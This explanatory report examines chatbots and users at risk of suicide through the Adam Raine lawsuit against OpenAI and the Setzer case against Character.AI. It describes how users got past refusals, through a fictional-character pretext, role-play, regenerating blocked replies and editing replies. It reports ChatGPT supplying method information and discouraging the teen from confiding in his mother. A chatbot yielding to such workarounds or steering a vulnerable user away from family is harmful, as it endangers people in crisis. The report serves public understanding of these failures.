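# Vulnerable users who steer chatbot conversations toward self-harm

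## How do chatbots come to talk with people about suicide?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and compute a likely continuation. People use chatbots for homework, computer code and recipes, and also to talk about loneliness, fear and, in a small share of conversations, suicide.

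Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and some of their families have sued. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose users talk with fictional characters. Plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions or failed to recognise signs of distress, according to Marketplace's *The promise and risks of AI for mental health support* (2026). Readers in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.

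### How a chatbot is made and run

Developers begin with a very large body of text, including books, web pages, forum posts and code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and at each point in the text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The training text contains both medical leaflets and despairing diary entries, so the model can continue either, and nothing at this stage favours a helpful continuation over a harmful one.

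A second round of training makes the model behave like an assistant. People write examples of good replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People also rate or compare the model's own replies, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this work for conversations about suicide. The company wrote guides to what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors then helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so the standard the model is trained to meet is somewhat unclear.

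OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated scoring rated the model 91% compliant with standards the company wrote itself, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the results don't measure how often either version fails in ordinary use.

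The model still needs software around it before anyone can talk to it. When a user sends a message, the software assembles one long text: the company's instructions, which the user normally does not see, then the conversation so far, then the new message. The model generates a reply one token at a time. When the user writes again, the software sends the whole transcript again. In many products, the software also inserts notes about the user or passages from earlier chats, a feature called memory. Memory does not guarantee that a warning sign in one chat carries over to the next. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* called it a research problem to determine how the model should respond when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

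Alongside the main model, companies run classifiers, which are separate programs that score messages for risks such as self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the product can block a reply, display a crisis line, notify someone or hand the conversation to a different model. In 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company says this kind of model applies safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but would also interrupt more people who are in no danger.

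Safeguards include training, instructions and separate software meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful replies. Most often, they are meant to produce a crisis referral, a reply that urges the user to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* that it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, to redirect the conversation and to show local crisis resources.

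How reliably this happens is disputed. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. The group's researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Los Angeles Times reported that clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis content sound, but that many conversations that should have led to a referral did not.

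*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, adds that explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts early enough and still got no timely alert, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced notifications.

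### General assistants and companion chatbots

Companies build general assistants, such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and carry out tasks, and companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. On a service like Character.AI, the text given to the model before the conversation includes a character definition, often written by another user, that describes the character the model should play and how that character speaks. Both kinds of chatbot use the same underlying technique. But a companion chatbot works poorly if it keeps stepping out of its role, which conflicts with safeguards that require it to do so.

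By contrast, OpenAI says its rules for users under 18 require ChatGPT to avoid romantic language, discourage teenagers from depending on it emotionally and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* also describes reminders to take a break and cues that identify ChatGPT as an AI.

People use the two kinds of product in overlapping ways, and researchers often count them together. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) puts ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI under a single definition. A user can also turn an assistant into something close to a companion. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her mother shared the exchange, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages, with reporters for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except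 ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother says that Rottenberg's human therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

Her case was extreme, but OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it.

### How many people do this

In the same October 2025 publication, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. NPR applied the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users and got about 1.35 million people a week.

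That total combines figures from two dates. The 900 million comes from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), which gave no new estimate of the rate, so the total is right only if the rate held steady while the number of users grew. It also covers only one week and one company's product. The number of different people who talk about suicide would be larger over a year, because they are not all the same people from week to week.

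The rate is uncertain because these conversations are rare. Suppose that 1,500 people in every million have such conversations in a week, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag about 2,500 people, 1,000 of them by mistake, and the apparent rate would be 0.25% instead of 0.15%. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half the true cases would give 0.075%. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the estimate is not precise enough for its second digit to be meaningful.

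Many more people bring chatbots less serious problems. Estimates of how many vary, mostly because the survey questions differ. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American 13- to 17-year-olds told the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 that they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (Hopelab, 2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support". *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) puts the share of adolescents who use chatbots for mental health advice at almost one in five.

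The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher figure when it surveyed more than 5,000 pupils aged 9 to 17. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. Those feelings include a good deal of ordinary worry. One 15-year-old whom Chatterjee interviewed was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

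More young adults appear to be using chatbots for mental health support. A survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 found that 34% had ever done this and 27% had done it in the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). Earlier estimates were 22.2% for 2024 and 24.1% for 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов*, a Russian-language report on the same study. Of those who used chatbots this way, 58.4% cited their availability at any hour, 49.6% thought them less judgemental than people, and 35.9% cited the cost of therapy.

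There is less evidence about adults of all ages. About half of Americans use chatbots (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*). NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools for mental health, but those tools include products other than chatbots. More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

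OpenAI's own usage research found that people treat ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2% of messages, Gizmodo reported. That makes the practice look less common than it does in surveys, but the findings don't conflict, because someone who asks for comfort once a month counts in full in a survey and adds almost nothing to a tally of messages. Averages also hide heavy users. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, by OpenAI's count, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, The Indian Express reported. The conversations in the lawsuits resemble that heavy use far more than average use.

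In the Jed survey, young people who used AI when in distress were more likely than their peers to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, cautioned that the data cannot show whether chatbot use worsens distress or distressed young people seek out chatbots. Either way, a company that offers a chatbot to the public should expect some of its users to be at risk of suicide.

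### How users steer a conversation

A chatbot's model computes each reply from the whole transcript, so everything a user types influences the next reply. Steering is anything a user says that moves the conversation toward a particular kind of reply, whether or not the user means to defeat a safeguard. Someone who writes about nothing but hopelessness for two hours is steering, and so is someone who asks to change the subject.

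In the simplest case, the user asks directly for harmful information or for agreement that death is the answer. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests. The user may then drop the subject, or may ask again, reword the question or return to it much later. Later attempts may succeed because safeguards that hold at the start of a conversation can fail as it goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness and says it is strengthening its protections for long conversations.

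A user may also give a reason for asking, such as a story or a school essay. If the chatbot then gives a reply it had withheld, the explanation has worked as a workaround, whatever the user's motive. Novelists and students do write about suicide, but a person in danger may give the same explanation, and the chatbot has only the text to go on. Some people may be writing fiction about a death they are considering for themselves.

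In role-play, the user assigns the chatbot a part or picks a ready-made character, and talk of dying may then be about the plot, the user's life, or both. A crisis referral would interrupt the scene. Some products also let the user rewrite the chatbot's replies. The saved conversation then shows the user's wording under the chatbot's name, and later replies build on it.

Turning down help is the least obvious form. The user says that a crisis line would be useless, that they have nobody to tell, or that the earlier remark was a joke. The user isn't asking for anything harmful, but each of these statements gives the model a reason to drop the referral and continue the conversation.

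Companies facing these lawsuits have cited such conduct in what could be called a misuse defence. They argue that the harm came from the user's own requests, workarounds or breach of the terms of use. By this argument, a company that trained its chatbot to refuse such requests and prohibited such use in its terms should not be held responsible for what a user obtained by evading the refusals and breaking the terms.

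## What happened in the Adam Raine case, and how did OpenAI answer?

OpenAI made this argument in November 2025, when it answered the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. He had used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months when he died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, wrongful death, and selling a defective product without adequate warnings. They asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. The court stamped their original filing, Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025), on 26 August 2025.

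Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes at length from the chats the family found on Adam's phone after his death. The complaint gives only the parents' side, with quotations chosen by their lawyers, and no court had tested the account when it was written.

### From homework help to a confidant

In September 2024, Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Renaissance. He asked which universities were hard to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school. In October he used it to study the driving rules for teenagers.

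Late that autumn, Raine asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. His dog and his grandmother had recently died, and he wrote that he felt nothing about it. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. He wrote that life was meaningless, but added that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded.

In December, Raine wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts, but that knowing suicide was possible calmed him. ChatGPT replied that he wasn't alone and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". This validated his feeling by treating it as understandable, which is different from endorsing the conclusion he drew from it. But the quoted reply contains no crisis referral.

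Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. They describe a pattern in which he asked a question, ChatGPT answered and sometimes added crisis resources, and he then asked for more. They also allege that his use grew to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March, often past two in the morning.

Some of ChatGPT's quoted replies are better than the parents' summary of them suggests. On 10 March, Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and wrote that fear of an afterlife and a little hope held him back. ChatGPT told him that he was describing suicidal ideation, and later in the exchange that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". He also sent a series of messages saying he would act that night. By the parents' own account, ChatGPT responded to each by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, but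 they object that it then continued the conversation.

Between 22 March and 4 April, Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. It warned him at least once that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention more than once, but it did not contact anyone. In September 2025, five months after his death, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent of signs of possible harm, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

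The quoted replies from the last week are harder to defend. On 6 April, ChatGPT discussed Adam's planned death in aesthetic terms, and the next day it told him that the timing he had in mind made "complete sense". When he wrote that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. (The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, five days before his death and the day before.) In the final conversation, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT assessed them. His mother found his body a few hours later.

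### The fictional reason

The exchange that matters most to the misuse defence took place around 21 March, shortly before the first of the four attempts. Adam asked a general question about suicide methods without giving a reason, and ChatGPT answered in detail. It then told him that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", he should say so and it would help make the scene accurate. It added that if he was asking for personal reasons, it was there for that too.

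Adam asked a narrower question, again without giving a reason. This time ChatGPT declined to answer and gave him crisis resources. When he replied that he was building a character, ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying, answered the question, and went on to practical detail. His parents allege that he attempted suicide soon afterwards, following what ChatGPT had described. He returned to the chat at 4:17 the next morning.

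Adam's statement about a character was a workaround, because ChatGPT gave the reply only after he made it. Raine and Raine argue that ChatGPT taught him the workaround. The order of events partly supports them, because ChatGPT had proposed fiction as an acceptable reason before he mentioned it. But he still asked directly first, and gave fiction as his reason only after ChatGPT resisted. He may have been looking for a way past the refusal, or repeating the phrase he had seen most recently.

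The workaround also explains less than it first seems to. Adam's opening question needed no excuse. In the last conversation, as his parents quote it, he made no claim about a fictional character, so such a claim could not have defeated whatever safeguard failed that night. ChatGPT asked why he was curious, he told it plainly, and it replied that it knew what he was asking and continued with its assessment.

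Adam's parents say that ChatGPT had his full history of suicidal thoughts available when it accepted the fictional reason. That is plausible but not certain, since the memory feature does not carry every earlier chat into a new one. In the final conversation, however, ChatGPT referred to a date that Adam had earlier named for his death, so at least some of that history was available to it when it answered.

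The complaint quotes Adam's words and ChatGPT's eventual answer, but it replaces the refusal between them with a bracketed note saying that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. A reader can't tell whether the refusal was one sentence or a long and serious attempt to get him to call someone. The difference matters to both sides, since a firm refusal would make his next message look more like deliberate evasion, but would also make it more surprising that seven words were enough to overcome it.

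### Replies about his family

The parents also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see how unwell he was. On 24 March, after telling it about an attempt, he asked whether anyone would notice a mark the attempt had left. ChatGPT said that people might and told him how to make it less noticeable. He later wrote that he had leaned in close to his mother so she would see it, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me."

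Three days later, he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone "actually sees" him. It also offered to help him think through who might be safest to talk to in real life, or to keep the matter between them.

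Adam was telling ChatGPT that he wanted another person to intervene, not asking for forbidden information, so a workaround can't explain these replies. The safest reply was to encourage him to contact a trusted person, which OpenAI says it trains the model to do.

One of ChatGPT's best-known replies to Adam reads somewhat differently in a fuller version. Raine and Raine say that Adam told ChatGPT he was close only to it and to his brother. They quote ChatGPT as replying that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. The family later gave PolitiFact portions of the transcript, which show that Adam had first written that his brother "isn't friends with me, he's friends with what I show him", so ChatGPT was taking up an idea he had already expressed. Tuquero also found that the reply was 384 words long and that the complaint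 quotes about 40 of them.

The context makes it less likely that ChatGPT introduced the idea that Adam's brother didn't really know him, but it doesn't make the reply a good one. Adam's message steered the conversation in the broad sense that it moved it towards agreement, but a person who confides such a thought to a friend isn't usually hoping to override the friend's judgement.

### The message counts and risk scores

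The parents allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The six-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT writes long replies to short messages and every mention of a suicide hotline adds to its total. A chatbot that answered each of Adam's 213 mentions of suicide with a careful paragraph about getting help could easily have used the word as often. The count does show that the subject filled the conversation, but judging how ChatGPT handled it requires reading the replies.

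A score of 90% means that the classifier rates a message as very likely to belong to its self-harm category, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. A worried friend or a novelist could write a message that scores high. Someone in great danger could also send one that scores low. For example, according to the complaint, the photograph Adam sent in his final conversation scored 0%.

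More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or less. Even if OpenAI had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have had 23 occasions to do so. According to OpenAI's documentation, as cited by the parents, the system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know how common such content was in the test. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

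The flags also rose over time partly because Raine was using ChatGPT more. His parents allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If that is right, the number of flags and the amount he wrote grew by roughly similar multiples, and the share of his messages that raised a flag may have changed much less than the weekly totals did. A human reviewer would still have had ample reason to look at an account with more than 20 flagged messages a week, especially since its memory feature had allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

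It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI could have seen this at the time. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems recorded all this as it happened. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so a lawyer with the saved messages could produce scores afterwards. Those scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not that any person or automatic rule had access to the result while Adam was alive.

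The parents point out that ChatGPT refuses to print the full text of a recent book because of copyright, and that it refused to make Adam a picture of a famous person. They argue that OpenAI could have blocked requests about suicide in the same way but chose not to, after it changed the rules that had required outright refusal. Deciding when to end a conversation with someone in distress is harder than refusing one request, but several of the worst replies the parents quote answered plain requests for information, where a similar refusal would have been enough.

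### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). As a fallback, the company argued that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", the harm resulted at least in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to an NBC News report quoted by Futurism.

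Defendants often plead overlapping defences like these early in a case so that they don't lose the right to rely on one later, but the terms have different meanings. Unauthorised use breaks the company's rules, unintended use departs from the product's purpose, and unforeseeable use is use the maker could not reasonably have expected. Unforeseeable use is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's position. Its rules already prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and it says that it has trained its models since early 2023 to guide people who want to hurt themselves towards help. OpenAI had therefore foreseen that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. It could argue more narrowly that it did not foresee how Adam would get past the safeguards, but ChatGPT's own offer to help with a piece of writing makes that argument difficult too.

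OpenAI cited several breaches of its terms. Users under 18 need a parent's consent, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, and no one may use the service for self-harm. Users also may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to the terms quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said Adam had disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. OpenAI also pointed to its advice that users not rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it.

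On the available evidence, the rule against bypassing safeguards fits the exchange about a character, at least if read literally. The advice about checking output fits poorly, because it protects people from wrong answers, and the Raines object that ChatGPT answered at all. The age rule raises a separate problem, apart from whether such terms bind a minor. Adam's parents allege that the memory feature had recorded that he was 16. If so, OpenAI's software had stored the fact that made his use a breach, and the service kept running.

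OpenAI's strongest factual point is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family doesn't deny that there were many referrals. His father repeatedly saw helpline messages when he read the chats, particularly where Adam had asked for specific information, according to a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reported that the family's lawyers later shared an analysis of the account with The Washington Post, which counted 74 warnings against suicide. The totals may differ because a reply that told Adam to talk to someone he trusted would count towards OpenAI's figure but might not count as a warning.

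Even the higher figure is consistent with the parents' account, in which ChatGPT gave a referral and harmful information in the same conversation and sometimes in the same reply. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline and then continuing does not interrupt a harmful conversation. Either total would help a court less than knowing how often ChatGPT gave a referral with a refusal, how often it gave one with an answer, and whether the proportion changed over the months.

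Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards may fail in long conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The amended complaint also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model passed 100% of single-question tests on self-harm instructions but 73.5% of tests that ran over several messages. The two tests used different material, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the results do show that the model could fail in a conversation even if no one had found an unusual trick.

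OpenAI also argued that Adam's risk long predated ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot that he had shown several risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. Both sides accept this, since his parents quote him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They disagree about what ChatGPT added to that risk.

OpenAI also said that, in the days and weeks before his death, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to others, including trusted people in his life. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes this passage, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) gives its wording as "cries for help, which he said were ignored". Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), had told a Senate subcommittee in September that the family had no idea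 Adam was suicidal.

Both accounts could be honest. Adam leaned towards his mother to show her a mark, and she may not have seen it or understood what it was. The chats record what he believed had happened, but they can't establish what anyone else noticed. If Adam said in the chats that his family had missed his signals, and ChatGPT agreed that this confirmed his fears and later advised him against confiding in his mother, those passages support both OpenAI's point about other people and the parents' point about isolation.

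### The family's reply and the sealed transcripts

The family's lawyers rejected OpenAI's answer at once. Jay Edelson called it "disturbing", Claims Journal reported. He accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else and of blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told Tuquero that the company was being disingenuous in shifting liability, and that it could not escape what ChatGPT had said on Adam's last night.

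The reply about the last night is more persuasive, because the quoted messages from that conversation contain a direct disclosure with no disguise. Wade-Scott also said that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said", which overstates the complaint's own evidence. ChatGPT told Adam to listen to the part of him that hesitated, warned him about the danger he was in, and repeatedly suggested that he get help. In the record his parents present, the chatbot gave him both sound and terrible replies, sometimes within minutes of each other.

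OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) explains that the company included some context in its answer, limited the sensitive material it cited publicly, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI's answer is therefore also selective, partly to protect Raine's privacy. The shortened refusal and the 40 words taken from a 384-word reply give OpenAI's objection some basis, but the omitted text could help either side.

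The complete transcripts could settle several of the factual disputes. They would show how often Adam gave fictional reasons, whether he did so before ChatGPT suggested it, how the 100 referrals were worded, and what came after them. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI added to its statement that the family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Later that month, none of the death cases against OpenAI had reached trial, according to a Washington Post passage quoted by Currier (2025). OpenAI said a court has since coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding.

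## What happened in the Character.AI cases, and who wrote the characters?

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida on 28 February 2024, aged 14, after months of role-play with fictional characters on the company's app. Adam Raine mostly wrote to ChatGPT as himself, but Sewell wrote as a character in a story and the chatbot answered as another, so the dispute is partly about whose words the messages were.

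Most of the public account comes from Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024). She sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked. Google told CBS News that it had no part in developing Character.AI (*Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*). The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida repeats many of Garcia's allegations, but no trial has tested them, and the judge took them as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

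### Ten months of role-play

Sewell began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. App stores then rated it for ages 12 and up, and Garcia alleges that he mentioned his age in chats. He talked with a teacher character and with one that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The most important was the queen Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. He called himself by names from the same fictional world, including Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero.

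The role-play was romantic and, Garcia alleges, often sexual. In one exchange that the court reproduced, Sewell wrote that his world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you". The story gave him a reason to live that depended on the chatbot. The character promised not to hurt herself either, then asked him to stay loyal and turn away other women who took an interest in him.

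By early summer, his family had noticed he was withdrawn. He left the school basketball team, came in late six times because he couldn't wake up, and fell asleep in class. Late in the year he began spending his snack money on the app's $9.99 monthly subscription. In November and December he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media. According to the complaint, neither the therapist nor his parents knew what he was doing on Character.AI. Garcia alleges that the app caused his decline. The order of events fits her claim, but it would also fit if he was becoming depressed for other reasons and found comfort in the app.

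In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character, and that both of them "get really depressed and go crazy" when they are apart.

### The exchanges about suicide

Garcia alleges that after Sewell told the Daenerys character about his suicidal thoughts, it repeatedly brought the subject up. It asked whether he had a plan. When he answered that he was considering something but had doubts, the character replied that this was no reason not to go through with it.

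Asking about a plan isn't a failure in itself. Clinicians ask the same question to judge how much danger a person is in, but they ask so they can act on the answer. The character's reply to Sewell's doubts is hard to read as innocent on its own, though the surrounding messages could change that reading.

The last exchange is harder to interpret. On 23 February 2024, Sewell got into trouble at school, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he would do anything to be with Dany again. Five days later he found the phone, opened the app and promised Dany that he would come home to her. The character called him Daenero and asked him to come home "as soon as possible, my love". Sewell asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself,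 and he died in hospital about an hour afterwards.

None of these four messages mentions death. A reader who didn't know the background would probably see a lovers' reunion in a fantasy story, or a boy who had got his phone back. Sewell's earlier message had linked getting back to Dany with staying alive, but his mother believes that by the end he linked it with dying. She told CBS News he thought that if he ended his life here, he could go into "her world".

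It is unclear whether the text the model received that night still included the exchange about a plan. If it did, the model had the context for the darker reading. It may not have, because a long chat can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and the software then has to leave out or shorten older messages.

Garcia's side saw something similar in a June 2024 test using an account registered to a 13-year-old. A character urged the tester to leave their reality and join it in its own. The character wrote that this might be dangerous, but agreed after the tester wrote about not wanting to be here anymore. The testers knew how Sewell had died and what they were looking for, so the result can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that the company's model could produce an invitation to another world without Sewell's influence.

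### How a character works

Character.AI offers ready-made characters, and users can also create their own, according to Garcia's complaint. The creator fills in a form with a name, a picture, a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 letters and spaces. A character also has a greeting, which opens each chat, and a definition. The definition can hold any text, but most creators use it for sample dialogue that shows how the character talks. The creator can then publish the character, share it by link or keep it private. The person who chats with it can add a persona, a description of the part they are playing.

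The greeting is the only message that users see exactly as the creator wrote it, and the site puts the creator's username next to it. The company's model generates every later line, using the creator's text and the conversation so far. Creators can see how many people have talked to their character, but they can't read the chats. If another user made the Daenerys character, that person could not have seen what Sewell wrote to her.

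The model also doesn't reliably follow the definition. Garcia's side created three characters to test this. One was instructed never to kiss anyone, but kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another, which was supposed never to tell stories, told one as soon as the tester asked. The third was instructed never to swear, but listed swear words on request. In a new chat it was more reluctant but still gave some.

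Garcia argues that the creators' control is an illusion and that the company operates every character. The tests support the first claim better than the second. In the story and swearing tests, the tester asked for what the definition ruled out and got it, so the person chatting can have more influence than the creator. Garcia also had a legal reason to play down what users contribute, because American law broadly protects websites from liability for what other people post. For the purposes of its order, the court accepted that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

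Sometimes the creator's contribution matters much more. Fortune (2025) reported that after Sewell's death, his mother found characters on the platform that imitated him. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child, according to Fortune's report on the platform's ban for minors (2025). Someone created that character, but the model wrote the flirtation, and Character.AI hosted the character until journalists drew attention to it.

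### Regenerating and editing replies

Users have controls that they wouldn't have in a conversation with another person. They can rate a reply or have the model generate a new one from the same transcript, even after a safeguard has blocked a reply. Gazetteer SF tried characters whose replies sometimes disappeared behind a warning about the company's guidelines, and found that one click produced a new reply, so the scene could continue.

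Editing a reply gives the user even more control, because later replies build on the user's wording. The site adds the word "edited" under the changed reply.

Character.AI relied on this feature when it responded publicly to Garcia's lawsuit. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that the company had investigated and found that Sewell rewrote replies "in a number of instances" to make them explicit. He said that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character". That second statement covers only the most graphic sexual replies. Ruoti did not say that Sewell wrote the replies about suicide or the invitation to come home.

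Garcia's evidence partly supports Ruoti, because the "edited" label appears in some of the chats she recovered. She says she can't tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful, though the company should have them. She also says that, as far as she knows, the replies shown in her complaint were not edited unless they have the label. The two accounts could both be true if Ruoti was describing labelled replies or replies that she didn't include in the complaint.

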